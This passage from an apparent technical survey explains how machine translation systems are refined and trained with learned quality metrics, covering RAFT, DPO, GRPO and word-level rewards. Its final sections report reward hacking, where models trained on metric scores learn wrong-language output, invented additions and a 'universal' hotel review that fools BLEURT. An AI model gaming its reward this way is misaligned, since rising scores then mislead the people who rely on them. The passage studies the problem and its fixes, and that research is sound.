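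Highlights also led people editing Italian translations to change more of the text, from 5% without highlights to between 12% and 16% with them. To check whether the highlights marked real problems, Sarti and colleagues compared them with the edits of people who had not seen any. Editors who saw xCOMET's highlights changed 28% of the highlighted text, while those without highlights changed 14% of the same passages. The 14% is more than the 6% expected from random highlights, so xCOMET did find some real problems, but its highlights also seem to have prompted many edits that people would not otherwise have made. People editing Dutch translations did not edit more when they saw highlights.

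New raters then counted the errors left in 148 segments. The figures below are averages over the three editors in each condition, with minor and major errors added together.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, unedited | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with xCOMET's highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with the translation model's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |
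| Edited with other professionals' highlights | 44 | 120 |

xCOMET's highlights brought no reduction in errors in either language. With only three editors per condition, the skill or habits of one person could account for much of the variation, including the apparently poor result for Dutch.

The highlights helped most clearly with serious mistakes. Sarti and colleagues had planted 13 critical errors in the translations, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and editors with highlights fixed 16% to 20% more of them. Most editors nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "not quite accurate enough to rely on them as a suggestion". Editors rated even the highlights based on other professionals' edits low for usefulness, so a more accurate metric alone might not persuade them that highlights are useful.

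### Training a separate corrector

The methods so far rely on a general language model or a person to improve a text using feedback. An older alternative is to train a separate model to correct the text and leave the original generator unchanged. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained such a model without human corrections.

The method generates several outputs for each input and scores them all. Whenever one output scores higher than another, the two form a training pair, and the corrector learns to produce the better one from the worse one. The program then adds the corrector's outputs to the collection, forms new pairs and repeats the training.

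Many possible pairs would teach the corrector to discard the draft and start again. Welleck and colleagues therefore favour corrections that stay close to the draft. The probability of choosing a pair is proportional to

exp(α · improvement + β · similarity),

where α and β set the importance of each part. For an invented translation example, take a draft that scores −6, with α = 1 and β = 5. One correction scores −1 and has a similarity of 0.9 to the draft, so its exponent is 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. A complete rewrite scores 0 but has a similarity of only 0.3, for an exponent of 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. The program would choose the smaller edit about seven times as often, although the rewrite has the better score.

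The tests covered writing arithmetic programs, writing sentences that had to contain certain words, and avoiding toxic language, but not translation. A corrector with 1.3 billion parameters raised the share of correct programs from 60% to 98% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 9% to 21% on a harder set. A corrector could also improve the output of much larger generators.

The arithmetic results benefited from a reliable score, because running a program shows whether its answer is right. For translation, the score would have to come from a learned metric. SEScore2 could provide it wherever the training sentences have references, and the trained corrector would not need references for new text. But if SEScore2 scored a bad rewording above a good draft, training on that pair would push the corrector to make good translations worse. This would do more lasting harm than a wrongly flagged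 error in LLMRefine's loop, which affects only one sentence.

Shiroma (2025), in *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, avoided this problem by training a separate English-to-Japanese corrector on pairs formed without a metric. Each pair consisted of the translation model's own output as the draft and the reference as the correction. The corrector raised the COMET-22 score from 0.8368 to 0.8451 but lowered BLEU from 49.89 to 47.96. Shiroma attributes the drop in BLEU to more varied wording and reports few cases of serious damage among the examples checked. The final system kept the uncorrected drafts among its candidates in case the corrector had made them worse.

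## Training a translation model on a metric's score

Training on a metric's score changes the translation model itself, unlike correcting single translations. Ordinary training teaches the model to assign a higher probability to the words of the reference translation for each source sentence. It does not reward good translations that are worded differently, and the model never has to continue a translation after making a mistake, as it must in real use.

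Reward-based training starts from the model's own output. For a source sentence x, the model π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable weights) samples a translation y, and the metric gives it a score R(x, y). The aim is to find the weights that maximise the expected score,

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where x comes from the training data and y from the model. Suppose a model translates "I've wanted to fly since I was a child" correctly with "seit" 30% of the time and wrongly with "da" ("because") 70% of the time. If the metric gives these translations 0 and −5, the expected score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5. If training raises the share of "seit" to 90%, the expected score becomes −0.5.

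The training program samples translations from the model and makes those that score well more probable. It can't directly use the usual method for neural networks, which is to change each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result, because words are discrete and there is nothing halfway between "da" and "seit".

No published experiment appears to have used SEScore or SEScore2 as the reward, so the evidence on training comes from related metrics such as BLEURT, xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX. The most similar work is *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation* (2023), which used rewards from small metrics trained on a language model's judgements instead of human ratings.

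### Three ways to learn from the same samples

Suppose a model samples four translations of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), and a metric scores them on SEScore2's scale. Three common training methods would use these scores differently.

| Translation | Score | RAFT | Preference pair | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We don't speaks Italian. | −1 | Fine-tune on it | Better | 1.02 |
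| We don't speaks Spanish. | −6 | Discard | Unused | −0.25 |
| We dont speaks Italian. | −2 | Discard | Unused | 0.76 |
| I don't speak Spanish! | −11 | Discard | Worse | −1.52 |

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) samples k translations and fine-tunes the model on the one the metric scores highest, as if it were a reference. It then samples from the updated model and repeats. This needs little more than ordinary fine-tuning software, but the model learns nothing from the rejected samples. In the example, all four translations contained errors, so the model would learn to write the best of them, "We don't speaks Italian." RAFT also depends heavily on the metric's choice, and when He and colleagues applied it to translation in 2024, the reward sometimes rose while the translations got worse.

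Google's Translate research team (2026), in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, used a similar selection step to prepare training data for its open translation models. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated 128 translations of each source text, and MetricX-24 selected the best without using a reference. Because this takes a lot of computation, the team first looked for source texts where choosing among many translations was likely to help. For each of about a million texts per language pair, Gemini produced its default translation and one random sample, and the team kept the texts where the sample beat the default by the most. Unlike in RAFT, the samples came from another model, and the team did not repeat the cycle.

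The second method learns from pairs of translations, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. For a better translation y₁ and a worse one y₂, its loss is

L = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]).

Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, β controls how strongly the model responds to the preferences, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 1 and the model doubles the probability of the better translation and halves that of the worse one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

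DPO uses only the order of the two translations. A pair with scores of −1 and −11 counts the same as one with scores of −1 and −1.1, even though the smaller difference may be a metric error. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) therefore uses a pair only if its CometKiwi-22 scores differ by more than 0.05. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) describes pairing the candidates whose scores differ most. Choosing pairs with a large gap reduces the effect of random noise, but it also favours translations that the metric has badly misjudged.

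Human ratings need similar care. The metric ReMedy learns from pairs of rated translations. When training it, its developers ignored differences of less than 25 points out of 100 in direct assessments. For the more detailed MQM ratings, *Remedy* (2025) gives a threshold of 0.1 points.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learns from all the samples. It gives each translation an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is than the others in its group:

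Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The four scores −1, −6, −2 and −11 have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3.94. The first translation is 4 points above the mean, so its advantage is 4 / 3.94 = 1.02. The others have advantages of −0.25, 0.76 and −1.52. Training then makes translations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

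An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second neural network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves memory and computation. Both methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an output, because a large step based on a few samples could damage the model.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of −0.1, −0.6, −0.2 and −1.1 would have given the same advantages. On an easy sentence, where all the translations are good, GRPO can therefore turn tiny score differences, which may be mostly noise, into a strong training signal. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

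The metric's accuracy is best known for the kind of text the starting model produces, so GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from that model. The penalty relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

KL = E[log (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

with y sampled from the model in training. The objective becomes J(θ) − β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would produce a certain translation once in 1,000 samples and the trained model produces it once in ten. The logarithm of the ratio is log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.5, this translation loses 2.3 points of reward, slightly more than the cost of two minor errors.

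The KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. If the starting model almost never used "seit" where it should have, learning to use it is penalized as much as learning an equally unlikely mistake. The penalty can also affect output length. According to *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which trained a reasoning model with PPO, a KL penalty lowers the reward for longer responses because it accumulates with each step.

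Another way to limit drift is to keep training on reference translations during reinforcement learning. *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation* trained its models on a weighted average of the reinforcement learning loss and the ordinary loss on references.

### An early test with BLEURT

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, wanted to know whether training on a learned metric would improve translations or just produce meaningless text that the metric liked. They trained on BLEURT in four language pairs. For each source sentence, the model produced ten candidates, and the loss pushed the one with the highest BLEURT score above the one with the lowest:

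L = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst)),

where s is the translation model's own score for a candidate and m is the required margin. An earlier method pushed down the model's favourite candidate instead of the worst one. Shu and colleagues found this unstable, because the favourite might be quite good, and lowering it could put a worse candidate at the top.

| Language pair | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
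|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian to English | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian to English | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese to English | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

BLEURT rose in all four language pairs and BLEU fell in three. Training on a form of BLEU instead raised BLEU by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. This may be partly because many of a model's candidate translations differ only in words that do not match the reference, so they get the same BLEU score and the model has little to learn from.

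For every language pair except Romanian to English, crowd workers compared 50 translations from the BLEURT-trained model with those from the original model. They judged mainly by the reference translation, since most did not know the source language. The BLEURT-trained model won 23% of the comparisons on coverage (how much of the content a translation keeps), lost 17%, and tied the rest. It won 24% and lost 22% on accuracy of meaning, and it won 21% and lost 21% on fluency.

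The lead in coverage amounts to about nine comparisons out of at most 150, which could easily be due to chance. In Japanese to English, where training changed the translations most, the BLEURT-trained model lost slightly more comparisons on meaning than it won. The results suggest that BLEU can fall sharply without a comparable loss of quality, but they are much weaker evidence that quality improved.

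### Rewards for single words

A metric that marks error spans can be used to reward each word separately, unlike BLEURT, which gives a single score. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used xCOMET to mark errors in each sampled translation. They gave each correct word a reward of 8, and each word in an error 4 if the error was minor, 2 if it was major and 1 if it was critical. If the metric marked only "da" as a major error in "Ich wollte fliegen, da ich ein Kind war", that word would get 2 and every other word 8.

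All words in an error span get the same reward. If the translation model splits a word into several tokens, each token gets the word's reward, so the metric and the translation model can divide words differently. A version of PPO then uses the rewards to update the probability of each token separately.

Ramos and colleagues compared five mappings for English to French, using NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the choice of numbers mattered. The last column shows the COMET-22 score after training, compared with 86.01 after ordinary fine-tuning alone.

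| Mapping | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen mapping | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| MQM penalties | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Chosen mapping, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Correct or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM penalties, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only the chosen mapping improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to its gradual steps. But the reversed version has equally gradual steps and did not help, so their explanation is probably incomplete. The result suggests that SEScore2's penalty scale may not suit training, even if it suits measuring quality. The chosen mapping also gives a point even for a critical error, so a model could collect more reward by writing more words. Ramos and colleagues say that limiting the size of each update helps prevent this.

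The models trained in the main experiments were NLLB and two larger language models, Tower and Gemma 2. The table gives COMET-22 scores for English to German on WMT 2024 data.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | One xCOMET score per sentence | Reward per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 65.20 | 65.50 | 66.43 |
| Tower | 72.18 | 72.73 | 74.66 |
| Gemma 2 | 69.86 | 70.82 | 71.12 |

Word-level rewards scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher. BLEU and BLEURT also improved, so the gain was not confined to metrics related to COMET. Oddly, BLEU rose from 45.63 to 46.58 on the English-to-French test, but chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07. Ramos and colleagues suggest that word-level training may have come at the expense of matching characters, but this is hard to reconcile with the rise in BLEU, which also measures overlap with the reference.

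Human raters confirmed only part of the gain. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from WMT 2018 data. They gave NLLB with word-level rewards 66.9 and 56.1 out of 100, compared with 66.8 and 57.6 for the version with one reward per sentence. Both versions scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning (64.5 and 54.2), but word-level rewards had no advantage over sentence-level rewards, although they had led by 1.1 points on COMET-22 on the same test set. In a second test, with translations by Tower that included longer texts, word-level rewards led by 2.3 points, and the lead was greatest for long texts. This makes sense because a single score gives less information about any one word as the text gets longer.

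The comparison also included contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that learned from pairs ranked by xCOMET. The translators scored its translations 59.5 and 53.2, lower than those from ordinary fine-tuning. CPO's pairs were fixed before training, so they did not reflect the mistakes the model made later, while PPO kept sampling and scoring new translations as the model changed.

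Continuous scoring with xCOMET took about 390 times as long per token as scoring with BLEU. But for Tower, xCOMET led to better translations than word-level rewards based on BLEU, with a COMET-22 score of 74.66 compared with 72.22.

### Learning from corrections

LLMRefine corrects translations after training is over, but two recent methods make correction part of the training.

In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate and to post-edit its own drafts. For each source sentence, the model writes eight drafts and then eight corrections of each draft, 72 texts in total. A correction's reward is the sum of its CometKiwi-23 score and a score for overlap with the reference, either chrF++ or BLEU. A draft's reward is the average reward of its eight corrections, so the model learns to write drafts that it can turn into good translations.

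One example is the translation of "She had a real fear of food waste" into Finnish. A draft that meant "a genuine concern about the loss of food" scored 1.28. One correction left the draft unchanged and also scored 1.28, while another replaced the word for "loss" with a misspelled word and scored 0.88. The average score of all eight corrections, 1.23, became the draft's reward.

The method is designed to reduce noise in GRPO. The mean of eight random translations is only a rough estimate of the score to expect, and an unusually good or bad group makes the advantages misleading. Corrections of the same draft tend to resemble one another, so their mean is more reliable. The total variance of the reward splits into two parts:

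Var(R) = E[Var(R | draft)] + Var(E[R | draft]).

The first part is the variation among corrections of the same draft, and the second is the variation between drafts. Comparing each correction only with others of the same draft removes the second part, so Shen and colleagues give the correction task eight times the weight of the translation task.

The reward also had to keep the model from copying its drafts. A correction that leaves the draft unchanged gets a reward of 0 if the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95. Outputs that repeat endlessly or are excessively long get −1.

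The tests compared PEGRL with MT-R1-Zero, which uses GRPO for translation only and sampled 72 translations per sentence to make the comparison fair. Both started from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained on only 6,000 to 7,000 sentence pairs per language. These are the results on WMT 2024 data:

| From English to | Metric | Qwen3-8B | MT-R1-Zero | PEGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
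| Finnish | CometKiwi-23 | 51.9 | 62.2 | 67.9 |
| Finnish | xCOMET | 58.2 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| Finnish | chrF++ | 45.9 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| Turkish | CometKiwi-23 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 68.1 |
| Turkish | xCOMET | 63.0 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| Turkish | chrF++ | 44.8 | 47.1 | 48.0 |

PEGRL's results are for translations the model has corrected once. In a smaller experiment, its uncorrected drafts also scored higher than MT-R1-Zero's translations, so the correction was not the only reason for the gain.

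The Turkish results depend heavily on the metric. PEGRL matched the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 68.1 on CometKiwi-23, which was part of the reward, but trailed it by 4.3 points on xCOMET, which was not, and by 8.2 on chrF++. Two language models also judged the translations, but no human raters did. For English to Finnish, GPT-5.2 preferred PEGRL in 627 of 998 cases and MT-R1-Zero in 361. For Chinese to English, Gemini 3 Pro's preferences were almost evenly split, at 459 to 453.

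The second method uses corrections to make preference pairs. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, first trained a language model to translate, mark errors and correct them. The model then translated new texts, listed the errors in its own translations and wrote improved versions. They paired each improved version with its original and used DPO to train the model to prefer the improved one. In the next round, one copy of the model translated while another, trained on its own earlier error reports, looked for mistakes. Its training examples included translations in which it had found no errors, to keep it from marking too many.

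The pairs need no human ratings or references, but the initial training relied on human MQM annotations and on explanations and corrections from GPT-4o. The following results are for Chinese-to-English translation across ten subject areas, with Qwen2.5-14B as the base model.

| Model or source of pairs | CometKiwi-23 | xCOMET | MetricX-23 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 79.42 | 90.37 | 4.64 |
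| Own corrections, round 1 | 80.38 | 92.40 | 4.24 |
| Own corrections, round 2 | 80.67 | 92.66 | 4.22 |
| Best and worst samples by xCOMET | 79.20 | 90.43 | 4.67 |
| xCOMET's errors, corrected by xTower | 79.85 | 92.93 | 4.25 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 80.29 | 91.54 | 4.33 |

Pairing the best and worst of the model's own samples barely helped. Sun and colleagues argue that such samples are often too similar in quality to teach the model much, whereas a correction is a deliberate attempt to improve the translation. The method that used xCOMET to find errors scored highest on xCOMET but did less well on CometKiwi-23, which they see as a bias towards xCOMET.

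The second round helped less than the first. By then the translator had improved more than the error detector, which had trouble finding the subtler mistakes that remained. Fixing only major errors in the first round led to worse results on all three scores than fixing every error.

The method assumes that every correction is an improvement. As with the corrector of Welleck and colleagues, a correction that made a translation worse would teach the model the wrong preference. The error detector may also repeat its mistake, because it learns from its own output. Sun and colleagues did not have people check the translations, so it is unclear how often this happened.

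### Combining several metrics

Every metric has weaknesses, and a developer can add several together in the hope that they have different ones. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes a reward with five parts:

- MetricX-24 scores the translation against the source. Its scale runs from 0 (best) to 25, so the reward is 5 minus the score.
- AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on MQM annotations, marks error spans without a reference.
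- chrF compares the translation with a synthetic reference. Its score counts double to bring it into line with the others.
- A prompted language model marks phrases that a native speaker would not use, unless the source is equally unnatural.
- A general reward model covers other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge reward or penalize particular words, while a score such as MetricX's applies to the whole text. The program calculates an advantage from each kind of reward and adds the two. For example, if a translation has a sentence-level advantage of 0.5 and AutoMQM contributes −1 for a mistranslated word, that word's advantage is −0.5 and the rest of the sentence keeps 0.5.

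Google's team compared the finished models with the original Gemma 3, using automatic metrics on 55 language pairs and professional MQM ratings on ten. The last row below is a simple average of the ten human results.

| Measure | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B | TranslateGemma, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 4.04 | 3.60 | 3.09 |
| COMET-22 (higher is better) | 83.1 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
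| Human MQM penalty (lower is better) | 6.43 | 7.94 | 5.85 |

Human raters mostly agreed with the metrics about the large model, giving it fewer penalty points than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs and about the same number in the two with German as the target language. In Japanese to English, its penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because it mistranslated more names, although other types of error decreased.

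The smaller model scored above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both automatic metrics, but human raters gave it a higher penalty in seven of the ten language pairs. In English to Serbian, its penalty was 15.8, compared with 10.4 for Gemma 3. The automatic and human tests used different texts and languages, which may explain some of the disagreement. But MetricX-24 was also used to select the training data and compute part of the reward, so the model's good score on that metric is weak evidence of its quality.

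The comparison does not show how much the five rewards contributed, because the models were first fine-tuned on selected translations. It also includes no human ratings for the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the small TranslateGemma may still be much better than the model it started from.

### Metrics and reward models

Developers of general-purpose language models also train on automatic scores, usually from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A reward model does the same basic job as a learned metric but has to judge many kinds of task. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers on reward models and on metrics have worked almost separately and keep rediscovering each other's problems. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to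 the other.

To show what reward model researchers may be missing, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi-22 on the harder translation questions in a reward model benchmark. The task is to pick which of two translations human raters preferred, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
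| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi-22, with only 550 million parameters, was the best at evaluating translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German, but it was far behind on translations into English. In a second experiment, on whether a summary is faithful to its source article, a metric trained for the task reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted language model. Small specialized metrics can therefore compete with much larger models in some cases, but the language models that WMT tested in 2026 were well ahead of CometKiwi-22.

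Benchmarks of this kind check whether a reward model picks the better output, but not whether the size of its scores is meaningful, which also matters in training. Gehrmann recommends testing both. Badly spaced scores would not affect DPO as long as the order is right, but they would affect GRPO. In the Italian example, if the metric had scored the last translation −51 instead of −11, the order would be the same, but the advantage of "We don't speaks Spanish." would change from −0.25 to 0.43. GRPO would then make that translation more probable, even though it names the wrong language.

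## Why the score can rise while translations get worse

Training on a metric's score improves translations only while higher scores correspond to higher quality. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the translations get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

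### Picking high scores also picks errors

A metric's score for a translation is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error.

Suppose a model writes eight translations that careful human raters would all score at −5, and the metric scores them between −8 and −2. A program that keeps the highest-scoring translation will keep the one scored −2, which is no better than the other seven. The metric may be right on average, but it overrates the one translation used for training by three points.

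When the candidates differ in quality too, the program picks partly for quality and partly for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If the errors average zero and μ is the average quality, the expected quality of a translation with score s is

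μ + (s − μ) · V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of the quality and V_e the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a translation that scores four points above average is only two points better than average. If quality varies a third as much as the error, it is only one point better.

As training improves a model, its translations of a sentence differ less in quality, so metric error accounts for more of the difference in their scores. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) compared metric scores with human scores for translations of the same source, using Hebrew-to-English data from WMT 2023. COMET's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.383 overall and 0.167 for high-quality translations only. For xCOMET-XXL, it fell from 0.381 to 0.140.

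Even so, in this simple case a higher score always means higher expected quality, though quality rises less than the score does. Random error of this kind can make the gains from training disappointing, but it cannot make the translations worse. Translations get worse only when the metric is badly wrong about particular kinds of output.

### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain a flaw that the metric always scores as perfect. As in RAFT, the training program samples eight translations per source, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes the model on it. The chance that none of the eight has the flaw is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so 7.7% of the kept translations have it. If the model copies its training data exactly, 7.7% of its outputs will have the flaw when the second round starts.

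The table adds invented scores on SEScore2's scale. The metric gives flawed outputs 0, while human raters give them −25. Both give all other outputs −3.

| Round | Share with the flaw | Average metric score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | −2.97 | −3.22 |
| 1 | 7.7% | −2.77 | −4.70 |
| 2 | 47% | −1.58 | −13.4 |
| 3 | 99% | −0.02 | −24.9 |

After t rounds, the share of outputs with the flaw is 1 − 0.99^(8ᵗ). Three rounds of choosing from eight have the same effect as choosing once from 512. A rarer flaw takes only a little longer to spread. One that starts in 1 of 10,000 outputs reaches 5% after three rounds and 96% after five.

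Flaws spread more slowly in real training, because a model does not copy its training data exactly and few flaws appear in the top-scoring sample every time. A flaw that never appears in the samples cannot spread. But when a flaw does spread, the average metric score does not show it.

### Overlong and wrong-language translations

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that a reference-free reward can rise while translations get worse. They tested RAFT on 12 combinations of three metrics, two models and two groups of languages.

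- **Metrics:** COMET-QE-DA, trained on direct assessments; COMET-QE-MQM, the same metric further trained on MQM ratings; and UniTE-MUP, which can also use references but here had only the source.
- **Models:** Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller NLLB.
- **Languages:** a high-resource group with English to and from Chinese and German, and a low-resource group with Ukrainian to and from English and Czech.

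He et al. first trained each model on ordinary sentence pairs, 2 million for the high-resource languages and 200,000 for the others. They then ran 10 or 20 rounds of RAFT, each with 1,024 source sentences and eight translations per sentence. They measured quality with BLEURT and COMET-22, neither of which was part of the reward.

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, its score rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four settings. In two of these, BLEURT rose at first and then fell, and in the third it fell from the start. Using the other two metrics as rewards led to the same problem in most cases.

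One Chinese heading about drinking whisky shows the errors involved. COMET-QE-DA gave these scores to three English or supposedly English translations:

| Output | Problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five tips on responsible drinking | Too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | In German | 4.58 |

Picking the highest-scoring output would have trained the model to add invented advice. The German version is a reasonable translation of the heading but in the wrong language, and a metric that compares only the meaning of source and output would not score it lower for that. Amrhein and colleagues also found that additions and wrong-language output were among the hardest error types for metrics in the 2023 ACES tests. In the training runs, both errors stayed rare through the early and middle rounds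 and then surged, much as in the idealised example.

The worst damage with COMET-QE-DA was to NLLB in the low-resource languages. These are the scores before and after training:

| Direction | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
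| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| **Average** | **71.2 → 73.6** | **59.4 → 41.4** | **39.5 → 20.7** |

On average, BLEURT fell by 18.0 points while COMET-22 rose by 2.4. Almost all of COMET-22's rise came from Czech to Ukrainian, where it gained 16.5 points although both other metrics fell sharply. He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET-22 did not detect this because it resembles the metric used as the reward.

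### The length and language penalty

The repair is a simple check on each candidate. If the translation is in the wrong language, or if its length divided by the length of the source falls outside an acceptable range, the program subtracts a penalty P from the reward:

r⁺ = r − P if the translation fails either check, and r otherwise.

He and colleagues set the penalty P to infinity, so a translation that fails either check never beats one that passes both. A language detection program checks the language, and the length ratio must fall within the range that covers the most common half of ratios in the ordinary training data. This range is strict, since about half of the reference translations in that data would fail, but with eight candidates there is usually another to choose.

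The table gives average BLEURT scores for all 12 settings, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Model and languages | Before training | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
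| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

Without the penalty, four of the 12 models ended up worse than they started. The others improved, partly because He and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on development data, which can avoid a late decline. With the penalty, 11 of the 12 improved. The penalty made the greatest difference for NLLB in the low-resource languages, where it turned large losses into gains of more than six points.

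Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with the penalty. They rated the trained model's translation as better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. They did not judge the low-resource languages, where the collapse had occurred, so the evidence that the penalty fixed it comes only from metrics.

In the low-resource languages, Llama 2 improved more from about 10,000 untranslated sentences than from up to 3 million additional web sentence pairs. He et al. suggest that many of those pairs were of poor quality.

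The penalty catches only errors that show in a translation's length or language. A fluent sentence of the right length about something else would pass both checks. He and colleagues suspect that other kinds of errors explain the one setting that still got worse, NLLB with UniTE-MUP in the high-resource languages. They also warn that language detection is unreliable for languages with very little text, which are often those that most need training without references. The penalty also did not stabilize minimum risk training, another training method.

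Wrong-language output remains a common failure. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports it in 92.43% of translations after training on a reference-free metric alone. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar drift in translation into Chinese and a similar penalty.

### Sentences that match any reference

A reference does not necessarily prevent the problem. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models on six metrics, nearly all of them used with references. They covered English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. Their method was minimum risk training, which generates several candidates for each source, here 12, and lowers the expected loss

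R(θ) = Σ P(y | x; θ) · Δ(y, y*),

where P is the model's probability for candidate y and Δ is larger the worse the metric's score for y against the reference y*. The model thus shifts probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones.

The English-to-German results show how differently the metrics behaved. Each row gives the relative change in three scores when the metric used in training reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

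| Metric used in training | Its own score | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT learned to output a German hotel review, whatever the source was about. The review praises the hotel's location and staff and contains a nonexistent word, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". The model produced this text for 689 of 3,003 test sentences and a version differing only in one capital letter for another 386, together 36% of the output.

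BLEURT gave the review a high score against every reference Yan and colleagues tried. The review scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence about sunshine. They call such a text a universal translation. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had simpler universal translations that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

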